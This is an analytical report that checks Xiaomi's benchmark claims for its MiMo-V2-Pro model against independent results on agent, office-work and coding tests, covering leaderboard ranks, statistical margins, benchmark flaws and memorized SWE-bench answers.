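The Decoder's Chinese ranking is easier to explain than its world ranking. Xiaomi's claim to second place in China was correct according to Artificial Analysis' scores on 20 March, when GLM-5 was the only Chinese model ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) reported that MiniMax-M2.7 had scored 50 and was now ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro. The Decoder probably used a version of the list that already included MiniMax-M2.7.

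The lead was smaller than the rounded scores suggest. Design for Online's *MiniMax* gives MiniMax-M2.7 an unrounded score of 49.6, only 0.4 points more than MiMo-V2-Pro's 49.2. The two models had different strengths:

| Test | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiMo-V2-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 75.7% | 68.8% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 47% | 42.5% |
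| Terminal-Bench Hard (terminal work) | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | 84.8% | 95% |

With the inferred weights, MiniMax-M2.7 gains about 0.9 index points over MiMo-V2-Pro on the first two tests but loses nearly all of that lead in customer support. Slightly different weights could therefore have put Xiaomi second in China.

The world rank is harder to explain, because another model ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro should have moved it lower. Adding MiniMax-M2.7 to Artificial Analysis's list puts MiMo-V2-Pro eleventh, so it could be seventh on The Decoder's list only if that list omitted four of the other models ahead of it. The list may have shown only the newest general-purpose models. That would exclude Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the two coding-focused Codex models, leaving MiMo-V2-Pro seventh.

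This is more speculative than the explanation for eighth place, because it requires more omissions and no other source indicates what was on the list. The Decoder may also have made a mistake. In the same paragraph, it confuses two agent tests, reporting MiMo-V2-Pro's PinchBench score as its ClawEval score. Seventh has the least support of the three ranks.

The next table applies each way of counting to the reconstructed leaderboard. The last column adds MiniMax-M2.7, on the assumption that it was not yet on the list on 20 March.

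| What is counted | Rank on 18–20 March | Rank with MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry, with ties broken by unrounded score | 10th | 11th |
| Every entry, with tied models sharing a place | 8th or 9th | 9th or 10th |
| Every entry except Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex | 8th | 9th |
| Only the newest model in each line | 7th | 8th |
| Only the newest general-purpose model in each line | 6th | 7th |
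| One entry per company | 5th | 6th |

Tenth place is the best rank to quote for March 2026. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, gives that rank on its overall leaderboard, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's selection of models.

### Fifth by company and ahead of Grok

Xiaomi's claim to be fifth by brand is easier to check than its claim to be eighth by model, because the check requires only each company's best score. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu AI each had a model that scored higher than MiMo-V2-Pro. The best scores given here for xAI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were lower. Xiaomi was therefore fifth on 18 March, and it fell to sixth once MiniMax-M2.7 was on the list.

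A ranking by company counts only each company's top model, so it leaves out some of the models above MiMo-V2-Pro that a customer could choose. On the reconstructed leaderboard, OpenAI had four models above MiMo-V2-Pro and Anthropic had three. GPT-5.2, one of the two models in Xiaomi's comparison, does not appear in a ranking by company because GPT-5.4 takes OpenAI's place.

The claim that MiMo-V2-Pro was ahead of Grok rested on a one-point lead, 49 to 48 over Grok 4.20 Beta. Allowing for rounding, the lead was between 0.7 and 1.7 points, which is too small, given the index's margin of error, to show that Xiaomi had the better model. But it put Xiaomi fifth by company instead of sixth.

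### How much a place was worth

The models around MiMo-V2-Pro scored so closely that a one-point change could move it several places. One more point would have put it ahead of GPT-5.2 Codex and possibly Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5, which could have made it seventh. One point less could have put it behind Grok 4.20 Beta. It might also have fallen behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had 48 points in January according to The Decoder's report on the launch of version 4.0, and so ranked about twelfth. All three reported ranks are therefore within the range that a one-point error could produce, even if everyone had counted the same models.

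Further up the list, the places were further apart in score. Claude Opus 4.6 led MiMo-V2-Pro by 3.7 points and about six places, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by four points but only about three places. The scores are a better guide than the ranks to the distance between two models.

Ranks also went out of date quickly. By 31 May, about ten weeks after MiMo-V2-Pro's launch, the model in tenth place had 54 points, with version 4.0 still in use. MiMo-V2-Pro's 49 would have left it five points short of the top ten.

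## How close it came to Claude Opus 4.6 on agent tasks

MiMo-V2-Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, a set of short everyday tasks that most leading models handled about equally well. It was clearly behind on harder agent tasks. Its Artificial Analysis results for office work imply that it would beat Claude Opus 4.6 in only about a quarter of comparisons. It did better against GPT-5.2, scoring higher on both tests Xiaomi highlighted but rating slightly lower in office work.

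Xiaomi based its claim on PinchBench and ClawEval, which it called OpenClaw's standard benchmarks.

| Model | PinchBench | ClawEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.5 | 66.3 |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **81.0** | **61.5** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.7 | 51.9 |

The Decoder mixed up the two tests, which made the ClawEval gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 look like half a point instead of 4.8 points. The caption under the article's chart has the right numbers.

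### PinchBench: half a point across 23 tasks

Kilo Code, which offers customers more than 500 AI models, made PinchBench to help them choose one for their OpenClaw agents. Kilo Code was also one of the five partners that offered MiMo-V2-Pro free at launch. PinchBench is open source, so anyone can inspect or run its tasks.

PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the 23 tasks in the version used in early 2026. Most are small jobs, such as creating a calendar file, looking up a stock price, writing a 500-word blog post or sorting emails by urgency. One only checks that the agent can reply with a greeting. Some tasks are graded by a program that checks the files and the record of the agent's actions, some by Claude Opus using a written marking scheme, and some by both.

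Each task is worth about 4.3 points of the total, so Claude Opus 4.6's half-point lead over MiMo-V2-Pro is about a ninth of one task. MiMo-V2-Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 is just under one task. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni scored 81.2, slightly more than the flagship MiMo-V2-Pro, which also suggests that the test barely separates models at this level.

Xiaomi labels its PinchBench figures as averages but doesn't give the number of runs or the spread. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* uses standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, to illustrate why consistency matters. If scores on single tasks vary by even the smaller amount, the average over 23 tasks would typically move by about one percentage point between runs, which is twice the gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

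Kilo also found faults in the first version. Grading sometimes started before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. At least one task was nearly impossible for most models. The leaderboard ranked models by their average over completed tasks, so a model that did one easy task perfectly could outrank one that did all 23 well. There is no sign that Xiaomi exploited this, but a half-point difference on this test is not evidence that either model was better. Version 2.0 has 148 tasks and reports how much the results vary.

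### ClawEval: probably five tasks out of 104

ClawEval comes from researchers at Peking University and the University of Hong Kong. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks: 161 general jobs such as coordinating email and calendars, 101 that involve images or video, and 38 consultations with a simulated client. The researchers run every model in their own framework, modelled on OpenClaw and Claude Code, to keep conditions identical. They don't use OpenClaw itself, despite Xiaomi's description. Fourteen of the tasks come from PinchBench, so the two benchmarks overlap slightly.

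The grading relies on what the agent did, not on its own account of it. Simulated services such as email log every request they receive, and the researchers also keep the agent's action record and the files it leaves behind. They calculate each score as follows:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the share of the task's requirements that the agent met, and robustness is how well it recovered from technical errors. If the agent takes a forbidden action, safety drops to zero and so does the total score. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people of that name. An agent that picks one without asking scores zero, and nine of the 14 models tested picked without asking in all three attempts.

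An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75. The tests behind the main results have no deliberately introduced errors, so robustness counts as 1 and an attempt passes if it meets about 69% of the requirements without breaking a safety rule. Each model attempts every task three times. The leaderboard uses the strictest measure, which counts only tasks that the model passes all three times.

Xiaomi's figures from March probably come from an earlier, smaller set of tasks. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses 104 fixed ClawEval tasks, and all of Xiaomi's percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 104. Claude Opus 4.6's 66.3% would be 69 tasks, MiMo-V2-Pro's 61.5% would be 64 and GPT-5.2's 50.0% would be 52. A random percentage would match only about one time in ten, so they are unlikely to all match by chance.

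If this is right, MiMo-V2-Pro was five tasks behind Claude Opus 4.6, which is too few to establish a difference. If the two models had different outcomes on 20 tasks, and each of those was equally likely to favour either model, a gap of four or five tasks would be typical. The 104 tasks in *Reward Engine* also include 36 pairs that are the same task in two languages, so they cover only 68 separate situations. On these figures, Xiaomi's description of the model as "approaching" Claude Opus 4.6 was fair.

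### Why GPT-5.2 has two ClawEval scores

GPT-5.2's score of 50.0 comes from Xiaomi's chart for MiMo-V2-Pro, and VentureBeat repeated it. The Decoder gave 59.6 when comparing GPT-5.2 with MiMo-V2-Omni. Xiaomi's announcement of MiMo-V2-Omni lists ClawEval among the tests it used, but its text gives no scores.

The 59.6 also fits the set of 104 tasks, as 62 passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 66.3 in both comparisons, so a different task set or scoring method probably doesn't explain the two GPT-5.2 figures. They more probably come from separate runs, perhaps at different reasoning effort settings. Ye and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points on the general tasks between low and high effort, but GPT-5.4, which is more closely related to GPT-5.2, varied by less than four points. One of the charts or The Decoder's article may also contain a mistake.

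MiMo-V2-Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 12 tasks if GPT-5.2's correct score is 50.0, but by only two if it is 59.6. VentureBeat's statement that MiMo-V2-Pro was "significantly outpacing" GPT-5.2 therefore depends on the lower score being correct.

### A wider gap in ClawEval's own results

Ye and colleagues tested MiMo-V2-Pro themselves, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 other models, but not GPT-5.2. They set each model to its highest reasoning level. MiMo-V2-Pro can't read images, so its results cover only the 199 general and consultation tasks.

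| Result on 199 tasks | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.0% | 80.4% | 3.4 |
| Tasks passed at least once in three attempts | 76.4% | 82.4% | 6.0 |
| Tasks passed in all three attempts | 57.8% | 70.4% | 12.6 |

The average scores were fairly close, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much more reliable. It passed 140 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 115 for MiMo-V2-Pro. About half of that 25-task gap comes from tasks that MiMo-V2-Pro never passed, and the rest from tasks that it passed only some of the time. Of the tasks it passed at least once, MiMo-V2-Pro passed 76% all three times, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average scores understate this difference for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

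Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.6% on the general tasks and MiMo-V2-Pro averaged 76.0%. Random variation doesn't explain this gap, since the standard deviations between runs were only 1.2 and 0.5 points, respectively. The two models were much closer on the consultations, where MiMo-V2-Pro averaged slightly higher, 81.0% to 79.6%, and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the most tasks passed at least once. However, MiMo-V2-Pro passed only 23 of the 38 consultations in every run, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.6.

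Claude Opus 4.6 itself played the client and graded the consultations, which could have favoured Anthropic. To check, Ye and colleagues retested three of the models with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first each time, by at least as wide a margin as before.

MiMo-V2-Pro ranked below Claude Opus 4.6 even though a smaller share of its tool calls were invalid. The test software rejected 1.4% of its calls, compared with 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% across all the models. This supports Xiaomi's claim that the model calls tools accurately. Overall, MiMo-V2-Pro tied for fourth with Gemini 3.1 Pro, behind the two Claude models and GPT-5.4 and just ahead of the other Chinese models.

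### GDPval-AA: expected to win about one comparison in four

GDPval-AA, the office-work test in the Intelligence Index, is better evidence than Xiaomi's charts because Artificial Analysis runs it. The rating of 1426 is Artificial Analysis's own measurement. VentureBeat presented it as Xiaomi's internal data and then reported that Artificial Analysis had "verified these claims", which makes one piece of evidence look like two.

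The models run in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's open-source agent framework, with access to a terminal and the web. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and could return a win, a loss or a tie.

Under the standard Elo formula, the lower-rated model's expected share of wins is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

In March, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1633, 207 points above MiMo-V2-Pro. That gap implies that MiMo-V2-Pro would win about 23% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, counting a tie as half a win (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(207/400))). GPT-5.4's lead of 241 points implies that MiMo-V2-Pro would win 20% of comparisons with it.

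Artificial Analysis's write-up of MiMo-V2-Pro doesn't include Claude Opus 4.6's rating. Artificial Analysis's *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Opus 4.6 at 1606 in February, "nearly 150 points" above GPT-5.2, and estimated that it would win about 70% of comparisons with GPT-5.2. The formula gives the same result. MiMo-V2-Pro was 180 points below Opus 4.6's February rating and would win about 26% of comparisons with it.

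Ratings shift as new models are added, so comparing ratings from a single date is safer. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, as archived on 29 April 2026, lists all the models together.

| Model | Earlier rating | Rating on 29 April | MiMo-V2-Pro's expected share of wins (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 1633 in February | 1676 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 1667 in March | 1674 | 18% |
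| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1606 in February | 1619 | 24% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | | 1511 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 1428 in January | 1470 | 42% |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **1426 in March** | **1415** | |

The margin of error is about ±26 points for MiMo-V2-Pro and ±32 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the combined margins put MiMo-V2-Pro's expected share against Claude Opus 4.6 between 20% and 28%, which rules out near-parity on this test.

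GPT-5.2 was also slightly ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro. GPT-5.2's score of 1428 dates from January and MiMo-V2-Pro's 1426 from March, so the near tie is misleading. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope* reported that GPT-5.2 was 144 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in February, which puts GPT-5.2 at about 1462 before Xiaomi's model came out. By late April, GPT-5.2 led MiMo-V2-Pro by 55 points, somewhat more than the combined margin of error of about 37.

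Claude Sonnet 4.6's result contradicts Xiaomi's statement that MiMo-V2-Pro had surpassed it in hands-on use, at least for office work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on this test, although Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) notes that the difference was within the margin of error. Even with reasoning switched off and effort set to low, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1455 points in April, 40 more than MiMo-V2-Pro.

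MiMo-V2-Pro can't read images, which probably explains some of the gap. Artificial Analysis observed that Claude Opus 4.6 often used an image viewer to check and correct its work. A text-only model can't check the layout of a slide or a chart this way. But vision alone was not enough to do well, since MiMo-V2-Omni, which can read images, had only 1322 points in April.

MiMo-V2-Pro led Chinese models when Artificial Analysis published its results in March, ahead of GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B. By the end of April, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5-Turbo, which were also released in March, were about 90 points ahead of it.

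The March ratings can't be compared with current ones. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and measures other models against it. The April scale appears to have used GPT-5.1 without reasoning as the reference instead, set at 1000.

### Whether training on agent frameworks inflated the results

Xiaomi says it trained MiMo-V2-Pro on "complex, diverse agent scaffolds", meaning agent frameworks. The company used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good work, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. This is a legitimate way to build an agent model, and it directly benefits customers who use OpenClaw. But the comparison could mislead if the model learned habits that suit these frameworks, or tasks much like those in the benchmarks, and does worse elsewhere.

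WildClawBench (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 60 original tasks, such as negotiating a meeting time over several rounds of email or getting undocumented code to work. Many take 10 to 20 minutes. The models work in a live copy of OpenClaw with a real browser, terminal and file system. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.6%, GPT-5.4 50.3% and MiMo-V2-Pro 40.2%. The scores are averages over several independent runs, according to the project's leaderboard page (WildClawBench, 2026).

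MiMo-V2-Pro was 11 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on WildClawBench, which uses OpenClaw, the framework Xiaomi had in mind when it designed the model. The gap was only half a point on PinchBench, which also uses OpenClaw, so the framework can't explain the difference. Task difficulty is a more likely reason, though some of WildClawBench's tasks also involve video or images, which puts a text-only model at a disadvantage.

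The researchers also ran four of the models on the same tasks in three other frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 was not among them.

| Agent framework | MiMo-V2-Pro | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 40.2% | 50.3% | 42.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude Code | 29.9% | 48.4% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Codex CLI | 35.3% | 56.8% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| Hermes Agent | 48.1% | 50.7% | 46.4% | 37.1% |

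MiMo-V2-Pro's score varied more between frameworks than any other model's, with 18 points between its best and worst results. It did best in Hermes Agent, where it came within three points of GPT-5.4, so there is no sign that Xiaomi's training suited OpenClaw in particular. It did worst in Claude Code, even though Xiaomi had said the model excelled in both Claude Code and OpenClaw.

It is harder to tell whether the training covered tasks like those in the benchmarks. MiMo-V2-Pro's gap to Claude Opus 4.6 on ClawEval grew from 4.8 points in Xiaomi's figures to 12.6 in the later results, which would fit a model better prepared for the earlier tasks. But the task set had also grown, and the scoring and settings may have changed. The model also did well in the consultations, a very different kind of task, which is some evidence against this suspicion. Xiaomi's launch texts don't list the training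 tasks.

### Where near-parity holds

| Test | Source of the result | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near-parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Xiaomi | 81.0 | 81.5 | Yes, but the test barely separates top models |
| ClawEval, March | Xiaomi | 61.5 | 66.3 | Possibly; the gap could be chance |
| ClawEval consultations, average score | Ye and colleagues | 81.0% | 79.6% | Yes |
| ClawEval, passed in all three attempts | Ye and colleagues | 57.8% | 70.4% | No |
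| WildClawBench in OpenClaw | WildClawBench | 40.2% | 51.6% | No |
| GDPval-AA, April | Artificial Analysis | 1415 | 1619 | No |

MiMo-V2-Pro also slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on τ²-Bench Telecom, the customer-support test in the Intelligence Index. The two models are therefore close on short tasks and some kinds of conversation, but not on long tasks, finished office documents or work that has to succeed every time.

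In its second launch text, Xiaomi made the more modest claim that MiMo-V2-Pro was in the same tier as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the independent results much better. On the April GDPval-AA leaderboard, MiMo-V2-Pro was about 90 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 200 above Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but below GPT-5.2.

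## How close it came to Claude Opus 4.6 on coding

MiMo-V2-Pro came within three percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, but by March 2026 the best models had almost the same scores on that test. Claude Opus 4.6 had a clearer lead in terminal work, scientific programming and web development. MiMo-V2-Pro beat GPT-5.2 at building web pages but probably trailed it on the other coding tests. VentureBeat gave MiMo-V2-Pro a score of 86.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which would have put it far ahead of GPT-5.4, but that figure is almost certainly a mistake.

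### SWE-bench Verified: 14 tasks out of 500

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task started as a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and a programmer later resolved it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the test itself, describes the procedure:

1. The model gets the project's code as it stood before the fix, along with the text of the report.
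2. It explores the code with tools such as a command line and edits the files.
3. Test software then runs hidden tests on the edited code. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The others pass on the original code and reveal whether the model has broken anything.

The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes. Nobody judges whether the code is readable or well designed.

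The Decoder reported the scores of MiMo-V2-Pro and the two Claude models. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's score when it introduced the model in December 2025.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Lead over MiMo-V2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 14 tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 400 | 10 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 398 | 8 tasks |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **78.0%** | **390** | |

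As with ClawEval, whether a 14-task lead is meaningful depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. If there were 100 such tasks, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10. If there were only 50, the typical gap would be about seven, and a lead of 14 would be hard to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's eight-task lead could be chance in either case.

The companies also tested their own models, so some of the gap may come from the test setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent framework, test environment and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Some developers have also left out tasks that didn't run reliably on their systems. For example, OpenAI used only 477 tasks for GPT-5. Xiaomi's launch texts don't describe the setup or the number of runs behind the 78%. Dataconomy (2026) lists the same 78% among results it credits to Artificial Analysis,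 but SWE-bench Verified wasn't one of the index's ten tests, so this is probably Xiaomi's figure repeated.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the test

On 23 February 2026, about three weeks before Xiaomi's launch, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

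To look for faults, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- **Tests that were too narrow (49 tasks):** These accept only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that uses any other name fails.
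- **Tests that were too wide (26 tasks):** These check for things the description doesn't ask for. In one task, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- **Other faults (7 tasks).**

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the test, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 tasks short of that score and MiMo-V2-Pro was 28 short, which left little room for a better model to pull ahead. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%, which would leave more room, but it too now labels the test "Flawed".

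A model can pass a faulty task if it has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that one of the fixes had removed.

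The 31 tasks are more than twice the gap between MiMo-V2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so memorization alone could account for a gap of that size. OpenAI tested neither model. Both very likely saw the projects and their fixes in training, since these are public, but there is no way to tell which model benefited more.

OpenAI had some incentive to move to another test, because GPT-5.2 didn't hold the record on this one. But OpenAI published its evidence, and some of the most damaging examples involve its own model.

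The scores had also nearly stopped rising. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but Claude Opus 4.6 didn't beat it, despite scoring four index points higher than its predecessor. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives MiMo-V2-Pro's successor 78.9%, an improvement of less than a point, although Xiaomi says the successor is much better at complex software engineering. A score of 78% therefore puts MiMo-V2-Pro among the strong coding models of early 2026, but can't show its rank among them.

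OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers. The text of Xiaomi's launch announcements gives no SWE-bench Pro score for MiMo-V2-Pro.

### The 86.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0

VentureBeat reported that MiMo-V2-Pro scored 86.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and attributed the number to Xiaomi's charts. Other results make this very hard to believe:

- **OpenAI's models:** A score of 86.7 would have been more than 11 points above GPT-5.4's 75.1% and 24 above GPT-5.2's 62.2%. Yet Xiaomi claimed only to be in the same tier as GPT-5.2 on coding agent benchmarks.
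- **Xiaomi's next model:** Xiaomi later reported 68.4 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which it presented as a clear improvement on MiMo-V2-Pro.
- **Terminal-Bench Hard:** MiMo-V2-Pro scored 40.9% on this separate test, about six points below the figure listed for GPT-5.2. The tasks differ, so the percentages aren't comparable between the two tests, but a model that trails GPT-5.2 on one is unlikely to lead it by 24 points on the other.

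MiMo-V2-Pro was also well behind Claude Opus 4.6 in an outside test. On Terminal-Bench, run with an agent framework called Terminus-2, MiMo-V2-Pro scored 42.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.8%, according to *Xiaomi MiMo-V2 Evaluation* by LayerLens, a company that sells AI testing.

LayerLens reports these results as 2,720 and 3,760 correct answers out of 6,400, but the sample was probably smaller. All its counts for this test are multiples of 80, and 6,400 is 80 times 80, so the test most likely had 80 tasks, of which MiMo-V2-Pro solved 34 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 47. A gap of 13 tasks would still be larger than chance normally produces, unless the two models' results differed on more than half of the tasks.

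The LayerLens percentages aren't comparable with the companies' own. LayerLens gave GPT-5.4 45.0%, 30 points less than OpenAI reported for Terminal-Bench 2.0. LayerLens doesn't say which version of the test it used, and it ran GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning in at least one other test.

It is unclear which benchmark the 86.7 comes from. Xiaomi published its benchmark charts as images, and the text of its two announcements mentions neither Terminal-Bench nor that number. VentureBeat may have taken it from a neighbouring result, since Xiaomi describes its results under the headings of coding agents, general agents and tool use. Xiaomi may instead have reported 86.7 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 with an unusually favourable setup, but this is less likely because it would have had good reason to use the same setup for the next model.

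MiMo-V2-Pro's real score was probably much lower. If the ratio of its score to GPT-5.2's were the same as on Terminal-Bench Hard, it would have scored about 54%. This is a rough guess, but it is consistent with its successor's score of 68.4.

### Artificial Analysis's coding score

In the coding category of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.6 led MiMo-V2-Pro by 48.1 to 41.4, more than twice the gap on SWE-bench Verified. The index result is better evidence than the SWE-bench one because Artificial Analysis ran both models itself and neither scored close to the maximum.

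Scientific programming and terminal work each account for about half of the difference. The terminal lead is less certain because it comes from only seven successful attempts.

Even without GPT-5.2's SciCode result, the category's weights narrow down its coding score. If its result on Terminal-Bench Hard was the 47.0% that MEO Advisors lists, its coding score was:

(2 × 47.0 + SciCode) ÷ 3

GPT-5.2 was probably ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro in this category, possibly by as much as Claude Opus 4.6 was. It would have fallen below MiMo-V2-Pro's 41.4 only if it had scored less than about 30% on SciCode, 12 points worse than MiMo-V2-Pro, which is unlikely for a model with a higher overall score. With about 50% on SciCode, it would have matched Claude Opus 4.6.

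### Code Arena: about one win in three

Code Arena compares models by user vote. A user asks for a website or web app, two anonymous models each build one, and the user picks the better result. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, users see the result even if it contains errors. The site, Arena, then calculates ratings from all the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely each model is to beat each of the others. A gap between two ratings means the same as it does in Elo.

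Mordi, on the news site Aigazine, reported a rating of 1436 for MiMo-V2-Pro and 1548 for "Anthropic's Claude", without specifying which Claude model. A copy of the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *AI Code Arena* identifies that model as Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking mode off. With thinking on, it scored two points lower, well within the margin of error.

| Model | Rating | Votes | MiMo-V2-Pro's expected share of wins |
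|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1548 ± 12 | 4,059 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1521 ± 9 | 5,876 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1437 ± 7 | 17,483 | 50% |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **1436 ± 16** | **1,350** | |
| GPT-5.2 | 1400 ± 16 | 1,531 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1386 ± 6 | 17,832 | 57% |

The ratings of 1436 and 1548 are probably accurate, because Arena's own pages support CodeSOTA's copy, though they don't confirm the two ratings directly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that MiMo-V2-Pro joined Code Arena on 20 March. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) describes Xiaomi as a "top 6 lab" there but gives no rating for its model. It also puts Grok 4.20 Beta 28th and GPT-5.4 at high effort in the top six, as CodeSOTA's table does.

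Xiaomi ranked sixth among companies, but MiMo-V2-Pro ranked 13th among models because Anthropic alone had five entries above it. A difference of 112 points means that voters would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to MiMo-V2-Pro about two times out of three, though Mordi describes the gap between the top models as narrow. Allowing for the margins of error, MiMo-V2-Pro would be expected to win between 32% and 37% of the time.

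MiMo-V2-Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 is also larger than the combined margin of error of about 23 points. This is its best coding result against OpenAI's model, though GPT-5.2 may not have been at its strongest setting. Arena added separate entries for "gpt-5.2" and "gpt-5.2-high" in December 2025, and the 1400 score is for "gpt-5.2", which presumably used less reasoning.

The votes cover a fairly narrow kind of programming. CodeSOTA describes the contest as including debugging, algorithms and code review, but Arena (2026) describes it as front-end web development, which means building the parts of a website that users see and click on. Voters can judge how a page looks and whether its buttons work, but probably not whether another programmer could maintain the code. Xiaomi had advertised the model's front-end skill with demonstrations that included a page in the style of a 1990s magazine and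 a 3D tower defence game, so the votes are a fair test of that part of its claim.

The ratings now describe a much older field. On 4 December 2026, Arena (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 1,883.

### What Xiaomi's engineers reported

Xiaomi said MiMo-V2-Pro surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.6 in coding ability, and that its own engineers, after "deep evaluations", found that using the model felt close to using Claude Opus 4.6. Xiaomi credited the model with better system design and planning, more elegant code and more direct ways of solving problems.

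Engineers who use a model every day can notice things that automatic tests miss, including code style and planning. But this finding is closer to a testimonial than a test result, because Xiaomi doesn't say how many engineers took part, what work they gave the models, how they scored it or whether they knew which model they were using. The engineers were also judging their own employer's product.

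The claim about Claude Sonnet 4.6 is easier to check, and the available results go against it. Sonnet 4.6 led by eight tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which could be chance, and by 85 points on Code Arena, which is too large a gap to be chance. Xiaomi's stronger successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, later scored 26 overall to Sonnet 4.6's 30 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Xiaomi's engineers may have found MiMo-V2-Pro better on their own projects, but no independent coding result here puts it ahead.

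Xiaomi's more modest "same tier" description fits the Code Arena votes well. MiMo-V2-Pro was level with Gemini 3 Pro there and ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In April 2026, Xiaomi published a comparison on MiMo Coding Bench, its in-house test of tasks such as understanding a codebase, building a project and reviewing code. Xiaomi captioned the chart "closing the gap to Opus 4.6", referring to MiMo-V2.5-Pro. By Xiaomi's own account, the newer model still trailed Opus 4.6, and MiMo-V2-Pro had presumably been further behind a month earlier.

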